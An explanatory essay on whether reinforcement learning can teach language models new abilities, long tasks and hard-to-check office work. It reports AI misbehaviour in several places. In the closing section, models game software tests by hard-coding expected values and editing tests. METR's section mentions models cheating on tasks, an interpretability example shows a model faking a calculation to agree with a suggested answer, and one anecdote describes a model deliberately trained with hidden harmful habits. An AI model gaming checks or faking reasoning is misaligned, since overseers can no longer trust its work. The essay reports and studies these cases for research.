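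*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed to solve the other. After RL on these pairs, models also did better on chains of three, which were longer than those in training. Average accuracy was 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 40 and 58 percent after ordinary RL on the separate problems. These are averages over eight attempts, so the gain may partly reflect greater reliability.

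Some combinations are much harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in *a* − (*b* − (*c* − *d*)). A pass@k score would not show this because it measures only whether the model reached the target. *Primitives and Paths* cites another study in which RL made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, but weak planning kept them from solving more novel problems.

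Whether such results count as new abilities depends partly on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for cases where the trained agent solves a problem that the base agent could never solve, even with unlimited attempts. Almost nothing could literally meet this standard, because a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability and so would eventually write any given answer. Yue and colleagues suggest a more practical threshold on their website. RL might find the answer within millions of samples if the base model has one chance in 10,000 or 100,000 of being right, but it is extremely unlikely to if the chance is one in ten billion. On the evidence so far, RL can teach a model to solve problems that were practically out of its reach when it has already learned the component skills, but there is little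 sign of it doing so when an essential skill is missing.

### What an employer needs

Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify a correct attempt, which is easy in a test because the examiner has the answers. In real work, some actions can't be repeated hundreds of times to find an attempt that works, such as filing a tax return, emailing a client or deleting a database. Even when mistakes are harmless, someone has to check the attempts, and a person who has to read 50 spreadsheets to find a good one would be better off making it themselves. A base model that succeeds 2 percent of the time needs 50 attempts on average for one success, while a trained model that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs just over one.

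Software is a partial exception, because a program can run the tests on every attempt. A company could in principle pay for a few hundred attempts from a base model instead of training it. But this would be extremely expensive for a task that takes an agent several hours, and passing the tests does not guarantee good code.

An employer gains from reliability alone, as in the earlier bookkeeping example, so the economic claim depends only slightly on whether RL adds abilities in the strict sense. Bricken's reply on narrowing is enough for tasks that the base model sometimes completes, and the experiments on combination suggest that training can teach a model some tasks that the base model never completes. If a necessary skill is missing, developers can have people demonstrate it, much as the teacher did for Cai and colleagues. Demonstrations cost money, but premise 5 already allows for that.

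Nobody can write demonstrations for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. For those problems, the case for AGI needs RL to discover solutions that neither the base model nor any teacher can supply, as it did in DeepMind's Go programs. Douglas may be right that enough computation would make this happen in language models, but the public experiments support him much less on this point than on office work.

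## Can a model learn long tasks from a score at the end?

Most office work requires carrying out familiar steps for hours or days without losing track of the task, rather than discovering anything new. Premise 3 is that RL can teach a model to do such work, even when the model is scored only at the end.

### Why length is hard

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of finishing a 100-step task from about 37 to about 90 percent. It also raises the length of task that the model has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes that length about ten times greater, so an improvement that hardly shows on short tasks can matter a great deal on long ones.

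The formula assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that he expected better models to recover from errors, and that a strong model might need only a few examples of how to do so. Suppose a model still errs on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Its effective reliability is then 99.9 percent per step, and it finishes the 100-step task about 90 percent of the time.

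In May 2025, Douglas gave up the "nines" diagnosis and told Patel that agents lacked context, the background information a job requires, and struggled with complex changes across many files. Bricken still held the "nines" diagnosis and thought a well-instructed agent could do much more than the average user assumed. He pointed out that in early 2024 people used models through a chat window, whereas agents could now fetch information and store notes for themselves. But his own example of a struggling agent, a version of Claude that played the video game Pokémon in public, fits Douglas's account better, because Bricken thought its main limitation was its use of memory.

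The two diagnoses overlap. An agent that hasn't been given the client's contract will probably get the payment terms wrong, however carefully it works. More practice at writing invoices won't fix this, because the terms differ from client to client. But RL could teach the agent to look for the contract before it starts.

### One bit per attempt

A more basic objection is that a score at the end carries very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set it out in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score can carry at most one bit, and it carries less when the result is easy to guess. For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, the average is:

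*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The table applies the formula to attempts of two lengths.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens (10,000-token attempts) | Bits per million tokens (million-token attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ord estimates that pre-training offers up to 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of its course. He puts the hard reasoning problems on which companies trained their first reasoning models at about 10,000 tokens each. He guesses that longer software tasks take a million tokens, based on tests in which OpenAI's o3 completed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At a million tokens per task, RL offers roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training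 for the same computation.

The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, so the objection bears on premise 3. A month-long project graded pass or fail yields at most one bit of feedback. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that learning this way was like sucking supervision through a straw.

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall well short of the limit in pre-training. He adds that developers can raise the limit for RL by giving credit for partial success. Bits also differ in value, he says, because it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

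The last point may explain why RL works as well as it does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, notes that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, while pre-training achieves almost nothing in ten. It suggests this is because a score carries few bits but all of them concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to a task such as finishing an expense claim. As evidence, the author compares RL with a method that trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token. The imitation method supplies far more bits from much the same material but works less well, so the number of bits cannot be what decides the outcome.

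The same post concedes much of the objection. It accepts that the model must already succeed sometimes, and that RL can only teach things a few bits away from what the model already does. Ordinary web text contains few examples of someone working through a long task with tools. Developers therefore add a stage before RL, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want from it. On this account, a model can finish learning a long task from a score at the end, but only after training on examples that someone has supplied.

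### Making the score go further

As in the earlier 20-step example, practice on short tasks can make a long one learnable. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, but it will complete a 10-step task 35 percent of the time, which is close to the rate at which a score gives the most information. If practice on 10-step tasks raises its accuracy to 97 percent per step, it will complete the 100-step task about 5 percent of the time. More than half of all groups of 16 attempts will then contain at least one success, so training on the longer task can begin.

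In 2024, Patel asked Schulman whether each increase in task length, from an hour to a week to a month, would take ten times as much computation. Schulman thought longer tasks would take more computation to train but doubted there would be a clean scaling law. He guessed that a model might reach a point where it could suddenly handle much longer tasks. He reasoned that people probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month as for next year, since language can describe any period of time. If models work similarly, they would not need to learn each length separately.

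Bricken replied that models can rehearse the hard parts. In a month-end close, most steps may be routine while one account causes most of the failures. In a simulated office, a developer can save the state of the books just before that account and have the model attempt it a thousand times, which takes far less computation than a thousand complete closes. The developer needs to know which part is hard and have a way to score it separately. That is straightforward when the accounts either balance or don't, but harder when the difficult part is deciding whether to trust a supplier.

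Developers can pay experts to break a task into steps and reward each one, or they can let the model keep trying until it earns the final reward. Douglas described this choice to Patel as a trade-off between people's time and computing power, and compared the second approach to letting a monkey keep hitting a typewriter. Companies were then spending much more on computing than on human data, although he expected the balance to change.

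Douglas also argued that attempts can run in parallel. A thousand copies of an agent, each working for eight hours, produce a thousand scores by the end of the day, whereas a single agent would need most of a year. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but uses just as much computation. It also can't shorten the wait when the result depends on events outside the simulation, such as whether a client renews a contract next spring.

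Douglas considered making money on the internet a distant goal that is easy to judge, and he thought models might train on it within a year or two. A profit in dollars can carry more information than a pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit. But profit also depends on luck, so the model may need many attempts to learn which of its decisions mattered. Douglas also warned that a model could pursue such a broad goal in many ways that nobody wanted.

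These replies make it plausible that RL can teach long tasks at an acceptable cost if the developer can simulate the work and the model starts out reasonably good at its parts. How well this works in practice depends on how much the model improves with additional training.

### What the training curves can predict

The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how success on mathematics problems rises with RL computation. Their results followed an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

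*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the success rate after an amount of computation *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the amount of computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, and *B* is 1, it reaches 40 percent when *C* equals *M*. Ten times as much computation takes it to about 56 percent, and another tenfold increase adds only about 3 points.

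Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000 hours, and the results stayed close to the prediction. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings, and that a method that leads early can fall behind later. Some of these differences had mundane causes. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

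Two of Khatri and colleagues' findings are encouraging for longer tasks. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. However, they tested their predictions mainly on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to pay for twice as much training on one kind of problem, but not to predict how long a task the model will be able to do. They left agents and tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work.

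Companies have reported a simpler, log-linear pattern, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Meta described this pattern for its Muse Spark model in 2026, measured on the training data. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed log-linear gains across many RL tasks. His claim supports Douglas's view that the method extends beyond competition mathematics, but outsiders cannot easily check it because companies often keep their training curves confidential.

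A log-linear trend cannot last forever on a test with a maximum score, and it can be hard to tell in advance when it will end. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a log-linear trend and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The run on mathematics alone followed the log-linear trend more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for programming and planning tests. Office work has more in common with planning than with competition mathematics, so forecasts of progress on it may be unreliable too.

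The starting model also affects what RL can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the better a model had become at predicting text, the better it did after a given amount of RL. This complicates the view, which TubeGraph attributes to Douglas, that large further increases in pre-training are unnecessary. They may be unnecessary for reaching a particular level of skill, but they still appear to make RL more effective.

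### How expensive more training becomes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much performance improves with increases in RL computation, such as the tenfold step from o1 to o3. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in RL computation raised o1's success rate from about 33 to 66 percent. Letting the model write about a hundred times as much before answering raised it from 20 to 80 percent. He estimated that matching the second gain would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation.

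Much of the benefit of RL also depends on longer answers. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, the RL-trained model did somewhat better than its probable base model at the same length, but most of the improvement came when it wrote about 30 times as much. Customers pay for the extra tokens every time they run the model, which matters to an employer deciding whether to give an agent a week-long job.

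Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much these figures show. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with missing labels. Better methods can also steepen the curve. Khatri and colleagues' improved recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as the GRPO baseline. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But Epoch agrees with Ord that harder tasks often require more steps and so more tokens.

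This criticism doesn't affect another part of Ord's argument, which is simple arithmetic. When RL takes 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training computation, which is hardly noticeable. RL was still a small part of R1-Zero's training, taking 3.75 percent as much computation as pre-training by Khatri and colleagues' account. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total computation by 5.5, and further increases in RL raise the total almost in proportion.

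In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that it had already used as much computing power on RL as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. In November 2025, Ord wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before companies could no longer scale up RL at little extra cost. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the companies' total computing power, unless they divert computing power from other uses.

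### How long a task can models now do?

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures task length more directly. It gives models tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The model may take much less time than a person, or more.

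The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the fifth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
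| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models downward by up to 20 percent, so the January figures are somewhat high. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series from 2019.

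Employers need a model to succeed more than half the time, so METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. Like the 50 percent horizon, it has been growing quickly, but from a lower starting point. If a model has the same small chance in every minute of work of making a mistake that ruins the task, its 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth. On that assumption, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks will complete 80 percent of 5-hour tasks, but it will reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents may not follow this pattern exactly, but it shows that the tasks a model can do dependably are much shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

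The latest readings are also the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. In June 2026, it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider them robust. An examiner can count such an attempt as a failure or a success, or leave it out. The choice matters more when a model cheats often, and long tasks give it more chances to cheat.

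METR's results are the strongest evidence for premise 3. When Ord set out the information objection in October 2025, he cited a horizon of about an hour and a half for o3. Within six months, METR had measured a horizon at least ten times as long. If the shortage of information were as severe a limit as his largest ratios suggest, progress would probably have been slower.

However, the trend does not show that scores at the end of long tasks caused the improvement. Over the same period, developers also improved their base models, their training data and the tools they gave to agents. Unlike much office work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, the conditions under which Douglas said agents did well. The horizon is much weaker evidence of how agents would handle vague assignments that depend on knowing the client.

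### Why growth may slow around 2030

All these trends depend on rapidly growing computation. Erdil and Besiroglu, who made the comparison with AlphaZero that Patel put to his guests, argue that this growth must slow around 2030. Computing power for training has increased several-fold each year because companies have bought more chips, built larger data centres and devoted a growing share of their resources to AI. None of these can keep growing much faster than the economy for long.

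Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, the computation used per run grows fourfold each year, and the price of computation falls by 30 percent a year. The cost of a run then rises 2.8-fold each year, reaching about $170 billion after five years and about $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, after ten. Different assumptions would change when the cost reaches that level by a few years, but not by decades.

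RL on its own may reach the limit sooner. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next would take about a million times as much RL computation. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 processors, that would mean replacing every processor with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. The estimate has the weaknesses that Epoch identified, and a method twice as efficient would halve the number of tenfold increases required from six to three, reducing the million to a thousand. Even a thousandfold increase would be very expensive for a company whose RL already costs as much as its pre-training.

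Douglas accepted the argument in part. It has little effect on his forecast for office work, because the latest date in that forecast, May 2030, is about when the slowdown is expected. If agents can do a job by then at a high price, the cost should keep falling as chips and methods improve, even if the largest training runs stop growing. The slowdown matters more for the AGI case. If RL needs several more large increases in computation to produce abilities that no teacher can demonstrate, most of those increases must come before 2030. After that, progress would depend much more on better methods.

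## Does the skill carry over to work that is hard to check?

Most of the evidence so far comes from maths, software and other tasks with definite answers. Much office work consists of advice, plans and letters, which no program can simply mark right or wrong. Premise 4 is that RL will work on these tasks too. In May 2025 Patel asked his guests whether any public evidence showed that RLVR in maths and code generalises to other fields, or whether the bet was just that models are now clever enough to act as critics there.

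His question describes two ways a model could get better at work that is hard to check. One is transfer, where a model trained on mathematics learns to check its reasoning and then gives better legal advice without being trained to. The other is a new reward, where a developer finds a way to mark legal advice and trains the model on those marks. Douglas answered with an example of a new reward, a recent OpenAI paper in which doctors wrote marking criteria for answers to medical questions, and models both answered well and marked reliably.

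### Turning a judgement into a checklist

A set of marking criteria like this is called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. It defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria that a marker can apply separately, each giving a result that another marker could reproduce. The simplest criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor.

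Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a formula for turning the marks into a reward:

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The usual calculation gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one for avoiding a likely mistake (0.9), for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly,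 uses the patient's data and explains his condition, but recommends all 780 units. It meets criteria worth 2.0 out of 5.3, so it scores 0.38.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when no attempt in a group is perfect. But adding up points is also dangerous, since in this example advice that could harm the patient earns more than a third of the marks.

A rubric also lets a marker without expert knowledge use an expert's. Judging that 150 units is a sensible dose requires a doctor, but anyone can check whether an answer recommends it. Douglas offered a similar rule of thumb, that a model can probably apply the criteria if an ordinary person could. He thought marking that required expertise or taste would be harder.

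### Is judging easier than doing?

Training with a model as the judge depends on work being easier to judge than to produce. When Patel asked how to stop models from writing "slop", meaning padded and lifeless work, Douglas said developers had to hope this was true. For example, it should be easier to notice that a model has created a million unnecessary files than to write a tidy program.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise quality in fiction that they do not reliably produce. Two small Qwen3 models each wrote *N* stories and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged the picked stories against single attempts by the same model. The picked stories won more than half the time even when *N* was 2, and their advantage grew with *N*. The advantage was larger for the model with 8 billion parameters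 than for the one with 4 billion. Strictly, this shows that small models tend to agree with a much stronger one about which of their stories is better.

Bricken expected the gap to change how people use agents. Once it is easy to have a hundred agents each produce an answer, he told Patel, the limit may be whether a person can verify them. He suggested that a finding is more likely to be true if 20 of the 100 agents report it. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the agents are copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

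His own field provides another reason for caution. Anthropic's interpretability researchers gave a model a problem involving a difficult cosine and told it they thought the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and agreed, but its internal activity showed it was working backwards from the suggestion. A model that does this when marking answers might approve one just because it sounds confident.

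### What HealthBench measured

Douglas did not name the OpenAI paper, but his description fits HealthBench, which the company released in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese-language test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

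OpenAI also checked the marker against physicians, who judged whether answers met given criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent, both among physicians and between physicians and the marker.

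GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709. This measure averages a marker's performance on "met" and "not met" criteria, so approving everything doesn't earn a high score. Because physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, a marker that always chose "met" would be right 77 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, so the result is at least reproducible.

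The model thus marks about as consistently as doctors do, which supports Douglas's claim that models are good enough to grade the answers. That is a modest standard, though, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, in ways that neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria could explain, and little came from some doctors being stricter than others. Many of the attempts that GRPO compares will be of similar quality, so the marks may be least reliable where training depends on them to separate one answer from another.

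HealthBench is also a test, not a training experiment. OpenAI measured how well existing models answered the questions and how well a model could mark the answers. It did not establish that RL in maths and code had made the models good at medicine, and their ability could have come from the large amount of medical text in their pre-training data. Douglas's best public example therefore shows that a usable reward exists for one field outside maths and code, but it does not show that training on such a reward works.

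### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this two months later. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and a smaller one, GPT-4o-mini, used the rubrics to grade the responses. Compared with a model trained on a judge's overall score out of ten, the best version had relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

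In a further experiment, they trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9 |
| A judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
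| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a good answer improved the result almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written unaided. The best results came from rubrics that contained expert knowledge, whether physicians wrote them or a model extracted them from a reference answer. An expert may therefore only need to answer the question and let a model write the criteria, which would lower the cost, but someone still has to know the answer. Using one list of general criteria for every question worked poorly in the main experiment, so each question needs its own list.

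The HealthBench gains in the main experiment may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. A model that had only learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have done well. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which does not have this weakness.

Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft, ran into the same problem in creative writing. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fixed rubric, its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories did not get consistently better. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare the new stories in pairs, and each story's reward on a criterion was the share of comparisons it won. They also added one criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half of the total weight, so the model had less time to learn tricks for any one criterion.

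With a fixed rubric, the trained model's stories beat the original model's about 55 to 65 percent of the time and then stopped improving. With the new method, they won about 75 percent of the time after 1,300 steps. Those figures come from an AI judge, but human readers also preferred the new stories over the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. The method also improved HealthBench scores by 14.6 percent. On another writing test, it scored 80.9, barely above the fixed rubric's 80.3.

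This is better evidence for premise 4 than HealthBench because humans judged the results. It shows that RL can improve work that no program can check, without new human marking or a stronger teacher. It leaves open how large the improvement can be, because beating a small model at short fiction is not a demanding test.

Companies had already adopted the approach for larger models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent on a mixture of checkable tasks and tasks that a model graded with a rubric. (Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the report, is not the podcast host.) Alibaba used RL in more than 20 fields for its Qwen3 models, combining fixed rules with AI judges. Neither case shows how much the rubrics contributed.

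### Does maths training help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at maths did not carry their gains into other fields. The training method made the biggest difference. Models trained with RL tended to improve elsewhere, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

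Such models differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems. One copy learned by RL from correct answers alone, and another imitated a larger model's solutions. The table gives the percentage correct on some of the tests.

| Test | Base model | RL on maths | Imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
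| GPQA-Diamond, science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA, health care | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

RL on maths alone improved science and programming considerably and did no harm on the other tests. Huan and colleagues suggest this is because RL changed the model much less than imitation did, and mostly made it more likely to use words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "but" and "so". Imitation changed how likely the model was to use many words unrelated to the task. If RL mainly teaches a habit of careful reasoning, it should help in science and code, and help less when a question depends on knowledge. The gain of under 3 points in health care fits this explanation.

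The size of the overall effect depends heavily on one test, ACPBench. The team summarised transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in maths and multiplies by 100. The RL model's index is about 80 on the four reasoning tests outside maths, but about 15 without ACPBench. Its ACPBench score rose sixfold, but imitation raised the score just as much, and the base model scored so low that it may have been giving some answers in the wrong format.

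All of these tests have right answers, so the experiment measures transfer from one kind of checkable work to another. It provides little evidence about advice or planning in a real office. The evidence from commercial models also concerns checkable work. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI's o1 improved most over its predecessor in fields with checkable answers. They also note that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without explicit training, but that task has a right answer too.

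### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Douglas accepted that RL-trained models were uneven, but expected this to pass. He reminded Patel that when models were the size of GPT-2, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, which meant training it further on that task alone. By the time of GPT-4, one model trained on a wide range of text did better than the small fine-tuned models. He thought RL was at the GPT-2 stage, and that transfer would become "extremely obvious soon" as companies used more computation for RL.

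The analogy with pre-training makes sense as a prediction about breadth. A model trained only on maths can get by with tricks specific to maths, but general habits are more useful across hundreds of kinds of task. Pre-training got its breadth with almost no extra work because people had already written about nearly everything, whereas for RL someone has to build each task and its scoring rule. Using more computation on the same few fields would repeat the growth in computation between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but not the growth in breadth.

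Douglas's other evidence was an agent that Bricken had built at Anthropic. One of the company's teams had trained a model to have a hidden fault and challenged other teams to find it within three days. The training data included invented news articles about 52 bad habits that AI models supposedly share, and the model had adopted those habits. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and discouraged people from calling emergency services. One team of researchers found the fault in 90 minutes. Bricken then gave a version of Claude the same instructions and tools, and it found the fault without help. It examined the most active internal patterns in the faulty model and found one connected with chocolate. When it then asked the model what to put in a tomato soup, the model suggested chocolate.

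Anthropic had never used RL to train Claude for this work, which Douglas described as a mixture of science, coding and understanding language. The case is good evidence against the claim that models can do only what RL has specifically taught them, but weaker evidence that RL produced the skill. Pre-training alone might account for much of the success, and the two men did not say how Claude would have done without RL. The task also resembles debugging a program, since somebody had planted a definite fault and the agent could test each guess immediately, advantages that office work seldom offers.

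### Taste

Douglas expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-level novel, because he thought taste was hard to train. He told Patel about a friend at an AI company who had tried to teach models to write. The friend struggled to hire writers whose taste he trusted and who would not encourage slop. The project worked to some degree, partly because the friend reduced the number of judges.

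A rubric does not solve this problem. Its author can ask for a consistent plot or no clichés, and training on such criteria should improve poor writing, as it did for Motwani and colleagues. But a book can meet every criterion and still be dull, and a great one may fail several. Doctors disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases even with written criteria, and literary judges have less to base their judgments on.

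The objection has limited force against the office-work forecast. A report to a manager or a reply to a complaint needs to be accurate, clear and polite, and someone with no special training could check much of that. Some office work depends on judgement that even experts struggle to put into words, such as deciding which job candidate will get on with a difficult team. Taste matters more for AGI, because original work in any field requires someone to recognise a good idea that nobody had described in a list of criteria beforehand.

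### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, objected more broadly on the same podcast in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He was puzzled that they did so well on tests but were disappointing in practical use, and suspected that RL might be partly to blame. If developers used RL to train models on tasks that resembled the tests, scores would rise faster than general ability. Sutskever thought that scaling up models another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they could do, and that the field needed new research ideas.

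Bricken had offered two replies to this kind of objection in May. The first was that people need more teaching than they remember. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time, for example, would probably look for a demonstration. The second was that models are still small. He compared a model of 2 trillion parameters with the brain's estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses, although he admitted he did not know how to convert one into the other. He said larger models learn from fewer examples, and that interpretability research suggests why. Small models tend to store the same idea separately for each language, while larger ones use one shared representation.

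These points make it plausible that generalisation will improve, but they do not show that RL will improve it. If better generalisation requires larger models, companies need more pre-training. Douglas himself told Patel that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do.

Sutskever's complaint about practical use was only an impression, and models have improved a lot since he made it. Still, the maths experiment shows the pattern he described. Training that more than quadrupled a model's score on competition problems barely changed its score on health-care questions. This weak transfer is a bigger problem for reaching AGI than for automating ordinary office jobs, where a company can supply more examples.

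### Gaming the score

Any score can reward the wrong thing. Reward hacking is when a model earns the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Patel and AJ give the example of researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down instead.

Language models do the same with software tests. Douglas told Patel that models sometimes search stored files to find out what a test checks, then write the expected values directly into the program. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, edited the tests so that its code would pass. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4, released that May, by improving the training environments, making the rewards clearer and monitoring the models.

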